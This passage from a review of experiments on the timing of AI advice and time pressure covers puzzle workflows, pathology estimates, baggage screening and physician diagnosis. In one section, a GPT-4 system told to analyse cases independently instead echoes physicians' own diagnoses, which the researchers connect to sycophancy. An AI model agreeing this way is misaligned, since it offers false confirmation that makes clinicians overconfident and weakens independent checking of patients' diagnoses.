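| Overreliance | 56% | 42% |
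| Flawed answers accepted per hour | 21 | 11 |

People using the one-step workflow finish 28 more puzzles and accept 10 more flawed answers. The two groups' difference in overreliance was not statistically significant in the first experiment, but the timed figures from the second give almost the same result, with the one-step group accepting about 21 flawed answers per hour and the other group about 12.

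This calculation depends on the recorded times covering both steps of the two-step workflow. The 2025 paper defines response time as the time from when the puzzle appears to when the participant submits an answer, which could mean the first or the final answer. The timed results suggest it means the final one. Participants in the two-step workflow took 15 seconds longer than unaided participants in the first experiment and 11 seconds longer in the second. Both groups did the same task up to the first answer, so the two-step group most likely spent the extra time reading the AI's answer and revising their own. The extra time is also within the 20 seconds allowed.

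Whether the time saved by the one-step workflow justifies the extra errors depends on how that time is used. If there are only 100 puzzles to solve, people take 65 minutes and accept 22 flawed answers with the one-step workflow, compared with 93 minutes and 17 flawed answers with the two-step workflow. They save 28 minutes but accept about five more errors. If there are always more puzzles to solve, the extra answers also count. In an hour, people earn about 66 points and lose 26 with the one-step workflow, compared with 48 earned and 16 lost with the two-step workflow. The one-step workflow is then better unless losing a point does at least 1.9 times as much harm as earning one does good. The harm could easily exceed that in cancer screening, where a missed tumour can be fatal.

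The AI's error rate also matters. If only 5% of its answers were flawed and overreliance stayed the same, the one-step workflow would accept 2.6 flawed answers per hour and the two-step workflow 1.4. That difference is small given that the one-step workflow completes 28 more puzzles. But overreliance might rise, because people have less reason to check an AI that is nearly always right.

### Time before the first answer and time to revise

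In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants solve spatial reasoning problems and estimate numbers of objects. Participants first answered without the AI, then saw its suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers limited the time for each step separately.

Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists did.

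Cao's result fits the idea that people in a two-step workflow anchor on their own answer. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed extra time as a remedy for anchoring on the AI's answer, and reported in *Deciding fast and slow* that it helped. Since time is limited, they also suggested giving more of it to cases where the AI is less confident.

Suppose our radiologist again starts from an AI score of 80% and lowers it by ten points per feature, but now has two images to read, both healthy. She needs three features to get down to 50%, where she no longer calls the image positive. If each feature takes ten seconds and she has 40 seconds, splitting the time equally gets her only two features per image, and she accepts both errors. If the AI is less sure of one image and she spends 30 seconds there and 10 on the other, she catches one error. This only works if the AI tends to be unsure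 when it is wrong.

The timer put pressure on both steps in Swaroop's two-step groups. The 8-point rise in overreliance could therefore reflect both weaker first answers and less time to revise them. Only a design like Cao's could separate these two effects.

Extra thinking time could also change which suggestions people follow. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used a two-step workflow with 30 decisions per person and an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time, depending on the task. It counted overreliance only when people first disagreed with the AI and then switched to its wrong answer, so it excluded errors they had already made. Forced pauses reduced this kind of overreliance. This is compatible with Cao's finding if extra thought makes people accept more good advice and less bad advice. However, the pauses also interrupted people, which may have prompted them to think again in a way that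 a longer deadline would not.

### Experiments since 2024

In a 2025 follow-up, Swaroop and colleagues studied whether different people should see the AI's answer at different times. All participants, 147 in one experiment and 526 in another, saw a timer, so the study did not repeat the comparison between timed and untimed work.

In the 2024 data, among people who worked with the mixture under a timer, the half who overrelied most on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when its answer came first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about equally well on hard puzzles in either order, and were faster when the AI's answer came first. This suggests that answering before seeing the AI's answer may be worth the extra time only for some people and some cases, but Swaroop and colleagues found the pattern by exploring data they had already collected.

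In the follow-up, a test of two puzzles with deliberately wrong advice predicted with 92% accuracy whether a person would fall into the half that overrelied on the AI. The system then showed likely overreliers the AI's answer first when the AI was certain, and gave them no AI help when it was uncertain. Overreliers who got this treatment scored 3 points above the AI's own accuracy. Those who always saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points below it, and those who got a random mixture scored 10 points below.

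However, the simulated AI was "uncertain" whenever its answer was wrong and "certain" whenever it was right, so the system hid every wrong answer from the overreliers. A real AI can be confidently wrong, which would make the benefit smaller. Accuracy across all participants also did not improve significantly.

The follow-up found another habit that persisted after conditions changed. After ten minutes with a random mixture of workflows, the people who overrelied less accepted 22% of wrong recommendations, whatever format they used next. Similar people in the larger experiment, who switched after only about six minutes to a policy that mostly showed the AI's answer first, accepted 41%. Swaroop and colleagues think six minutes was too short for them to learn to check the AI. But the people who had ten minutes had also seen more of the deliberately wrong recommendations, which could have made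 them more suspicious.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) also varied both order and time, but used a very different task. Its 393 participants imagined being on a city council deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in exchange for lawsuits being dropped. They read seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot study without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

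Participants had a chatbot available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot had access to the documents. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

With 10 minutes, people scored an average of 3.80 if they had the chatbot in the first third, 3.49 if they had it throughout, and 2.75 if they didn't have it. Late access did not produce a similar gain. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse, and people who started on their own wrote better essays. The effect of access timing depended significantly on the time available (p < 0.001).

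Early help was therefore most useful when time was short, which is consistent with the larger benefit of AI advice in Swaroop's timed groups. This result doesn't show whether people with early help accepted more wrong advice, because Zhi and colleagues never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document in their tests. An argument also counted the same toward the essay score whether the participant or the chatbot found it. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than those who never had it, so some of them may have relied on its summaries instead of reading. That would make it harder for them to notice any mistakes it made.

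The late group is also only roughly comparable to a two-step workflow. Its members worked alone for two-thirds of the time, but they didn't have to record a decision before using the chatbot. With a 10-minute limit, they had just over three minutes left to ask questions, read the replies and finish the essay.

### Lay people, artificial puzzles and frequent errors

It is hard to know how well the puzzle results apply to professional work. The participants were lay people recruited online, and no real patient depended on their answers. Everything they needed was on the screen, whereas a radiologist also draws on years of experience. About a fifth of those who signed up failed the practice puzzles and did not take part, so the results come from people who were relatively good at this kind of logic. Two in five of the AI's answers were flawed, a rate that would make many diagnostic systems unusable.

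Swaroop and colleagues also point out that new logic puzzles may force everyone to think carefully. Asking people to commit first would then make less difference than in routine work, where they might otherwise answer without much thought, so the experiments could underestimate the benefit of a two-step workflow. But the AI's reasons were easy to check against the rules, which could make early advice look safer than it would be when explanations can't be checked quickly.

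The artificial task does allow exact control. Swaroop and colleagues knew the best answer to every puzzle, while Fogliato's team had to rely on the majority opinion of radiologists who often disagreed. Swaroop and colleagues could also set how often the AI was wrong, make easy and hard puzzles look alike, and switch the timer on without changing anything else. In a hospital, busy periods may also bring sicker patients or less experienced staff, so a rise in errors would be hard to attribute to time pressure.

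The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to clinical work than its size. The overreliance rates of 59% and 44% depend on details such as how often a suboptimal medicine existed and how easily people could find a better one. Experts may still respond to time pressure in a similar way. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, a time limit raised the average weight experts gave to AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54.

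## Tumour estimates and baggage X-rays under a time limit

In many checking jobs, the evidence is an image rather than written rules like those in Swaroop's puzzles. Two experiments, one on tumour samples and one on baggage X-rays, tested how a deadline affects people's use of advice. Both varied the time limit but not when people saw the advice, so they can't show which order works better under a deadline.

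### Estimating tumour cells twice

Some genetic tests on a tumour only work if enough of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye, because counting takes too long. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 experts make this estimate for 20 images of breast and bowel tissue. Twenty-five of the experts were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They first made the estimates without AI, then assessed the same images two weeks later with the AI's percentage on the screen.

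The second session was a one-step workflow, but the researchers also had each expert's unaided estimate of the same image. They could therefore calculate how far each expert had moved towards the AI's estimate, which is normally impossible in a one-step workflow. But people's estimates can vary over two weeks even without advice.

Half of the images in each session had a 10-second countdown. The image and the AI's output blurred after about 7.5 seconds, but the experts could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended. Each expert started both sessions with the same set of images and the same time condition, so the timed images were apparently the same both times.

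The AI was a working cell detector, trained on only one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was very accurate on about half the images. On the rest, its estimates were substantially too high or too low.

Two other papers analyse this experiment. The first is *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), and the second, *Stuck on Suggestions*, is presented as an extension of that work. All three use the same 28 experts and 560 aided estimates, so they count as one experiment.

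| | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Average confidence with AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 3.63 |
| Correct first estimates that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

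### How far the experts moved towards the AI

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Weight of advice and reliance differ only when the final estimate falls outside the range between the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and she ends at 30%, her weight of advice is −0.5 because she moved away from the AI's estimate, but her reliance is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25.

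Average reliance was 0.06 higher with the time limit, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.10. (*Stuck on Suggestions* gives 0.48 and 0.54 because it excludes cases where all three numbers were the same.) The experts' confidence hardly changed, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the difference.

Relying more on the AI may have been sensible. The time limit added 1.7 points to the experts' average error when they worked alone, but only 0.5 points when they had the AI. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). The AI's overall benefit was significant, though practice could explain part of it because everyone worked alone first.

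The rise in reliance could also come partly from less consistent estimates. Suppose the pathologist ignores the AI's 60%, but her estimate happens to change from 40% to 50%. Her reliance is then 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If it changes to 30% instead, her reliance is 0.25. Because the measure can't be negative, these chance changes don't average out to zero. A deadline probably makes estimates more variable, which would raise measured reliance even if the experts paid no more attention to the AI. To find out how much, researchers would need a control group that estimated the images twice without AI.

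### Reliance as a weighted average

*Stuck on Suggestions* also measures the AI's influence with a linear mixed-effects model, which treats the aided estimate as a combination of the other two numbers:

aided estimate = constant + a × own first estimate + b × AI's estimate + personal adjustment + random error

The weights a and b are the same for everyone, and the personal adjustment allows for experts who tend to estimate high or low. If a and b add up to 1 and the other terms are zero, the aided estimate is a weighted average and b is the weight of advice.

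| | Weight on own estimate (a) | Weight on the AI's estimate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| All aided estimates | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Time limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The weights add up to almost 1 in each row. Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 50%. Ignoring the other terms, the model predicts an aided estimate of (0.57 × 20) + (0.41 × 50) = 31.9% without a time limit, and (0.50 × 20) + (0.48 × 50) = 34.0% with one. The time limit therefore moves her predicted estimate about two percentage points closer to the AI's.

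Unlike the reliance measure, the model accounts for the direction of movement, but less consistent estimates could still affect it. If a hurried first estimate reflects the expert's view of the image less accurately, it will predict her second estimate less well and *a* will fall. The AI's estimate also contains information about the image, so *b* can rise to compensate. *Stuck on Suggestions* doesn't test whether the difference between 0.41 and 0.48 is statistically significant.

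Each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, was associated with a drop in reliance of about 0.06, which is about as much as the time limit raised it.

The weight of the AI's advice was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the experts' own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that they followed good advice more than bad, but some of the difference would appear even if they couldn't tell the two apart. Suppose the true figure is 30%, the AI's estimate is 35%, and a pathologist who would usually say 30% happens to say 45% the first time. The AI's advice then counts as better than her estimate, and if she returns to her usual 30% two weeks later, she appears to have followed it even if she hasn't read it.

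### Advice that agrees with a mistake

Rosbach and colleagues looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already thinks. They examined cases where the experts' estimates were more than 5 points off both with and without AI. When the AI made a similar error and its number was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, the AI's weight was 0.60. When its number was further away, the weight was 0.43. An AI that makes the same mistakes as the experts may be especially hard for them to correct.

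They had expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but concluded that time pressure weakened it. For each point of difference between the AI's number and the expert's first estimate, the expert's final estimate differed from the AI's by 0.65 points without a time limit and 0.56 points with one.

These figures may only restate the increase in reliance. In a weighted average, an expert who keeps 0.65 of the original distance from the AI's estimate has moved 0.35 of the way towards it, and one who keeps 0.56 has moved 0.44. To show that the experts became less selective, the researchers would need to compare the weight given to similar advice with and without the time limit, and do the same for dissimilar advice.

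### How often wrong advice changed a correct answer

One kind of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice from it.

In fewer cases (29), an expert who had been wrong alone gave the right answer after correct advice. So when experts crossed the 25% line in the AI's direction, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though the AI reduced their average error. An estimate can become more accurate without crossing the line, for example by moving from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55%.

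An overreliance rate would count only the estimates where the expert had been right alone and the AI was wrong, which were probably a minority of the 560. If there were 120 of them, the 38 changed answers would give a rate of 32% rather than 7%. But the AI may not have caused all 38 errors, since an expert who says 27% one day could say 23% two weeks later without any advice.

The number of changed answers was the same with and without the time limit, but this is weak evidence that pressure has no effect. Even if we treat all the estimates as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 4 percentage points, which is more than half of the 7% rate.

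It is also uncertain whether time pressure made the errors larger. The average error in the changed answers was 8.4 points higher with the time limit, but each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the reported spread, runs from about 4 points lower to 21 points higher.

Rosbach and colleagues suggest that greater reliance on the AI made these errors worse. In the weighted-average model, however, the time limit moves the final estimate by only 0.07 times the gap between the AI's number and the expert's own. Even the largest possible gap, 100 points, would add 7 points. The rest of the 8.4-point difference must come from something else, such as chance or hastier judgement of the image.

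### Searching baggage in five or ten seconds

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, studied time pressure in a task with a yes-or-no answer. They analysed data from 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in 240 baggage X-rays, half of which contained a weapon. The researchers randomly assigned each person a limit of 5 or 10 seconds per image. Everyone screened half the images with an automated aid and half without, in counterbalanced order.

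Before each image appeared, the aid showed a red circle for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and the signal stayed visible during the search. It didn't show where a threat was. The aid was right 85% of the time. In each block of 60 images, it raised 8 false alarms and missed one threat, so about 22% of its red signals and 4% of its green ones were wrong.

The researchers recorded the search with a computer mouse instead of tracking eye movements. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second before it turned grey. They then moved a small window over it to uncover one part at a time.

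The first four rows of the table are calculated from the averages that Rieger and colleagues report. The times are only for correct answers given before the deadline.

| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Threats missed | 6% | 15% |
| Harmless bags called threats | 14% | 18% |
| Time per bag with a threat | 3.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Time per bag without a threat | 6.5 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
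| Share of the image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% |

The shorter limit mostly reduced the time people spent on harmless bags. This is consistent with people searching until they find a threat, because they can stop early only when a bag contains one. Under the 5-second limit they searched faster but uncovered less of the harmless bags before deciding.

The hurried group was worse at telling threats from harmless items and less willing to say "yes". The second difference could be partly due to the scoring rules, because running out of time counted as answering "no threat". More timeouts would therefore look like greater reluctance to say "yes".

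Time pressure also made the location of the threat matter more. In each half of the experiment, one quarter of the image contained 70% of the threats. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the threat was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, there was no difference.

### An aid that hurried people did not follow more

The aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%. People missed about 10% of threats with or without it, but their false alarm rate rose from 13% to 17%. If all the extra false alarms came from the 16 harmless bags that the aid wrongly marked as threats, it caused an additional error on about 15% of them. The true figure may be higher, because correct green signals probably prevented some false alarms on other bags.

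Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people depended more on the aid when they had only 5 seconds. The aid's effects on accuracy, search time and the area searched did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers suggest that following the aid less was reasonable, because people did better without it.

This explanation fits the 10-second group better than the 5-second one. On a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes threats from harmless bags, regardless of their willingness to say "yes", the 10-second group scored 2.81, the aid alone 2.59 and the 5-second group 1.96. The 5-second group could therefore have gained by using the aid more. However, they may not have noticed that the aid was better, because its overall accuracy was 85%, barely above their 83.7%.

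The experiment also had little chance of detecting some kinds of overreliance. Each person saw only two threats that the aid missed, too few to measure how often a green signal led them to overlook a weapon. Rieger and colleagues didn't separately report how people responded to wrong advice, so the overall accuracy could hide a change in how often people followed it.

Other experiments have found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rieger and colleagues cite work by Stephen Rice and others in which extreme time pressure made people follow a reliable aid more, sometimes improving their accuracy. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Rieger and Manzey (2020) as evidence that people can rely on an aid less when time is short. That study tested baggage-screening aids of high and low reliability.

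### Following advice further or more often

The pathology experiment suggests that experts under time pressure move slightly further towards the AI's number. In the baggage experiment, people either called a bag a threat or didn't, so it could show how often they changed their answers but not how far. Neither experiment found that a deadline made people change to a wrong answer more often.

In Swaroop's second puzzle experiment, by contrast, a timer raised overreliance when the AI's answer came first. People under time pressure may follow advice more when it is clearly better than their own hurried judgement. The AI in that experiment was much more accurate than hurried people working alone, whereas the baggage aid was only about a percentage point more accurate than people with 5 seconds per image. However, the tasks and participants also differed in many other ways.

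A small change in how much people rely on advice may also change few of their decisions. Suppose a pathologist estimates 20%, correctly below the 25% needed for sequencing. Under the weighted-average model, the AI's estimate must be above 33.2% to raise hers past that threshold without a time limit, and above 31.3% with one. The time limit changes her decision only if the AI's estimate falls between those two values. A laboratory with many samples close to 25% would have more such cases, so the same small increase in reliance could cause more wrong decisions there.

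## Written diagnosis with the AI as first or second opinion

In the studies described so far, the AI gave a mark, a number or a single answer. A large language model, a system trained on text that can write and converse, can also list several possible diagnoses, give reasons for each and comment on the physician's own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do better consulting such a model before or after they work through a case themselves. Everyone had one hour for up to six cases, so there was some time pressure, but it was the same for both orders.

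### The system and the scoring

Everett and colleagues gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for discussing a diagnosis with a physician. The physician pasted in a written case containing the patient's history, examination and test results. The AI listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps, such as further tests. It could then compare its diagnoses with the physician's in a table, with criticisms of each one, and the physician could ask it questions.

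In the AI-first group, physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving any answers (a one-step workflow). In the AI-second group, they first answered with the help of conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and revised or kept their answers (a two-step workflow). The comparison table appeared straight away in the AI-second group but was optional in the AI-first group, so order wasn't quite the only difference between them.

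For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders who didn't know which group an answer came from marked each answer out of 19, with 15 points for the possible diagnoses and the evidence and 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps.

| | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
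| Cases analysed | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who asked the AI nothing further | 11% | 33% |

Almost all of the 70 physicians worked in internal medicine, and 39 were still in training.

### Scores with and without the AI

Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%, significantly less than either AI group. This score comes from the AI-second group's first answers. Part of that group's 6.8-point improvement could come from the second look, as in the sequential studies of computer marks. Less careful first answers could also make both AI groups look better by lowering the score they are compared with.

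The AI alone averaged 87% on 30 sampled responses (the paper's abstract gives 90%), so physicians did not clearly outperform it in either order. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used the same cases and scoring with an unmodified language model, and access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' performance. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to their custom instructions, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

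The next table compares the two orders directly. The differences are in percentage points, and positive values favour AI first.

| Part of the score | Marks available | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 19 | 3.0 | −1.7 to 7.6 | 0.22 |
| Possible diagnoses and evidence | 15 | 0.4 | −2.0 to 2.6 | 0.74 |
| Final diagnosis and next steps | 4 | 8.9 | 1.1 to 16 | 0.026 |

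The overall difference was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues had planned a trial with at least an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Judging by the interval, they would have needed about five times as many cases to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A large advantage for the AI-second order is still unlikely in this setting, because the interval extends only 1.7 points in that direction.

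Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, or about one extra mark every three cases. This advantage matters more for patients than its four marks suggest, because physicians act on these decisions. But this was one of three secondary comparisons between the orders, and multiplying its p-value by three, the usual simple correction, would raise it to about 0.08. The test also treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed several, so the interval is probably too narrow.

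Physicians in the AI-second group were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists who committed to their findings first. The physicians started with full marks for the final diagnosis and next steps in 61 cases, and they improved their score in 52 of the other 85 or so. Their score fell in only 12 cases, by a single mark in all but one. Even the 14 physicians who asked the AI no further questions changed something in their answers.

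The study design may explain this willingness. The system set the physician's diagnoses beside its own and criticised them, and the physician had to decide explicitly whether to revise. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, could glance at the AI's findings and move on.

### Time per case

The AI-first group was 57 seconds faster per case, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Six physicians, all in the AI-second group, had not followed the instructions; some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues removed these six, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds and the difference grew to 92 seconds, which was significant (p = 0.016).

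This second result, called a per-protocol analysis, estimates how long the workflow takes when people follow it. Its weakness is that it removes people from only one group. The six must have been quick, averaging about 470 seconds per case if they completed as many cases as their colleagues. Removing them gives a fairer estimate if they were quick because they skipped steps. But if they were just in a hurry, the AI-first group probably included similar people, who stayed in the analysis and lowered that group's average time.

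At these average speeds, six cases would take 63 minutes with the AI first and 69 with the AI second, so most participants could not have finished them all. Everett and colleagues told participants to put quality ahead of quantity, which should have reduced the pressure.

### When the AI sees the physician's answer first

Detection software for scans analyses the image without knowing what the radiologist thinks. In the AI-second group, however, the AI received the physician's answers along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but Everett and colleagues noticed that it didn't seem to do so.

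The researchers checked this with a random sample of 58 encounters from two of the six cases, half from each group. For each one, they asked whether the AI's supposedly independent list included everything on a physician's initial list. The AI-first group gave no initial answers, so the researchers compared that group's AI lists with the initial lists of AI-second physicians who had worked on the same case.

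| | AI had seen only the case | AI had also seen the physician's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All three diagnoses on the AI's list | 3% (1 of 29) | 48% (14 of 29) |
| All next steps on the AI's list | 24% (7 of 29) | 52% (15 of 29) |

Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the physician. They connect it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers often train these models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Telling the model to ignore the physician's answers doesn't remove them from its input.

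An AI that repeats the physician's diagnosis can make her too confident. Suppose she thinks her diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, and an independent AI would list it 90% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. If that AI lists it, the chance that she is right rises to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 82%. But if the AI lists whatever she has typed in, its agreement is not evidence, and the chance is still 60%. A physician who doesn't know that the AI does this will treat its agreement as independent evidence.

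The overlap doesn't show that the AI's lists became worse. A list of five can hold all three of the physician's diagnoses and two others, and including her suggestions could be useful if the AI then criticises them. Researchers would need to score both sets of lists to find out whether seeing her answers made the AI less accurate. The check was also unplanned and covered only two cases, although the difference between 1 in 29 and 14 in 29 is unlikely to be due to chance.

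This complicates the comparison between the two orders. If the AI-second group did slightly worse, it could be because physicians stuck to their first answers or because the AI gave them a less independent opinion. A hospital could avoid the second problem by having the software analyse the case alone and withhold the result until the physician has answered.

### Physicians thinking aloud

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment published in *Management Science*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud while making diagnoses. This can reveal how physicians reached their answers, which scores can't show. Some physicians received the AI's advice together with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and some had no AI. The experiment varied presentation order but not time pressure.

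Physicians who received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis had the best accuracy and calibration (how well their confidence matched their accuracy), and those without AI had the worst. The recordings showed that physicians who diagnosed first went through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons, which may explain their better results. They were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

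This benefit is stronger than in the veterinary study, where committing first mostly reduced agreement with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Diagnosing first could help if, for example, the AI suggests a blood clot in the lung because the patient is breathless and has a fast pulse. A physician who has already worked through the case may remember that the patient also has swollen legs and a history of heart failure, and can ask whether the AI's explanation accounts for them. A physician who reads the suggestion first may look mainly for signs of a clot.

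The results differ from Everett's, where the AI-first order did slightly better, if anything. One possible reason is that Everett's AI scored so well that physicians had less to gain from being selective about following it. Everett's comparison table may also have made physicians in both groups think about the AI's reasons.

Thinking aloud might have made Yin and colleagues' participants more careful than usual. All three groups thought aloud, so this can't by itself explain why one group did better, but the benefit of diagnosing first may depend on having enough time to diagnose properly.

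An early suggestion could also affect which information a physician collects. This effect can't be measured in written cases that supply the history and test results in advance. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with a simulated heart attack patient, compared medical students and physicians who received a wrong diagnosis before assessing the patient with others who received a correct one or none. The wrong suggestion made a wrong final diagnosis more likely and changed how participants questioned and treated the patient. The trial did not vary when the suggestion arrived, but it shows a risk that a physician who consults an AI early will never ask the question that would reveal the AI's mistake.

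### The belief-adjustment model

Psychologists studied the order of evidence long before they studied the order of AI advice. Hogarth and Einhorn developed the belief-adjustment model in papers published between 1987 and 1992. In this model, a person adjusts her current belief each time she receives new evidence:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of evidence − reference point)

Belief runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a person judges evidence as simply for or against a hypothesis, its strength runs from −1 to +1 and the reference point is zero. The weight then depends on the direction of the evidence:

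- For evidence against the hypothesis, weight = α × old belief.
- For evidence in favour, weight = β × (1 − old belief).

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, describe how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence, respectively. The weights create a contrast effect, in which the same piece of disconfirming information has a greater impact when the anchor is larger (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*).

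Suppose a physician thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has pneumonia. The patient's history supports the diagnosis with a strength of +0.4, and a clear chest X-ray counts against it with a strength of −0.4. Both α and β are 1.

| Order | At the start | After the first piece | After the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, then X-ray | 50% | 50 + (50 × 0.4) = 70% | 70 − (70 × 0.4) = 42% |
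| X-ray, then history | 50% | 50 − (50 × 0.4) = 30% | 30 + (70 × 0.4) = 58% |

The person making the diagnosis gives more weight to whatever she learned last. The X-ray lowers her estimate by 28 points when it comes second, but by only 20 when it comes first. Under the ordinary rules of probability, the same two pieces of evidence would lead to the same estimate in either order.

The gap between the two final beliefs is α × β × the size of the positive evidence × the size of the negative evidence, here 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. It is therefore largest when two strong pieces of evidence conflict. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), which applies the model to auditors, explains that the model predicts no order effect when both pieces point the same way.

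When people state a belief after each piece of evidence, as in the example, the model predicts that later evidence will outweigh earlier evidence, which psychologists call a recency effect. When people give only one judgement at the end, the model predicts the opposite, a primacy effect, because they anchor on what they saw first and make a single adjustment for everything else.

Experiments support the first prediction better than the second. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects when the evidence conflicted, and larger ones when the pieces were further apart, even after training designed to help participants. Practice doesn't seem to remove order effects either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and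 identification, and order still affected their beliefs even though they learned after each plane whether they had been right.

### The order of clinical evidence

Physicians also give more weight to what they learn last. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent a short case about a young woman with painful urination to 400 randomly selected family physicians, and 315 returned usable answers. The history and physical examination supported a urinary tract infection, but the laboratory results did not. Half the physicians read the history and examination first, and half read the laboratory results first. All estimated the chance of infection after each piece of information.

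Both groups of physicians started at about 67 to 68% after reading the woman's complaint. Those who read the history and examination first ended at 50.9%, and those who read them last ended at 59.1% (p = 0.03). Everyone had the same information, so the difference of about 8 points came from the order in which they read it.

The belief-adjustment model can reproduce these averages. With α and β set to 1, and strengths of +0.25 for the history and examination and −0.33 for the laboratory results, a physician who starts at 67.6% ends at about 51% in one order and 59% in the other. This only illustrates the model, because some pair of strengths would fit almost any similar pair of averages.

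A more demanding test of the model is whether early information dominates when physicians give a single judgement at the end, as it predicts. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, gave family physicians a case about a patient with a temporary neurological problem, a normal brain scan and a history of lung cancer. The physicians estimated the chance of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. They thought the attack was less likely when the lung cancer came at the end of the case than at the beginning. This happened both when they gave estimates after each piece of information and, contrary to the prediction, when they gave them only at the end. The effect appeared in both more and less experienced physicians.

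These results make the effect of AI advice harder to predict. If physicians treat the AI's answer like any other piece of evidence, it should have more influence when it comes last, so a two-step workflow could increase overreliance. But the veterinary and prostate radiologists tended to agree with the AI slightly less when its answer came second. Perhaps people are more reluctant to revise a diagnosis than a probability estimate. Some may also barely look at advice that comes late.

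### AI summaries before or after customer reviews

Where AI text appears can change how much it influences people, even when they have not committed to a decision. In *First Impressions*, a September 2026 study of online shopping, Wang, Goyal and colleagues had 278 US adults judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half of them then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews themselves, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each stage, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend, both on five-point scales. The study did not vary time pressure.

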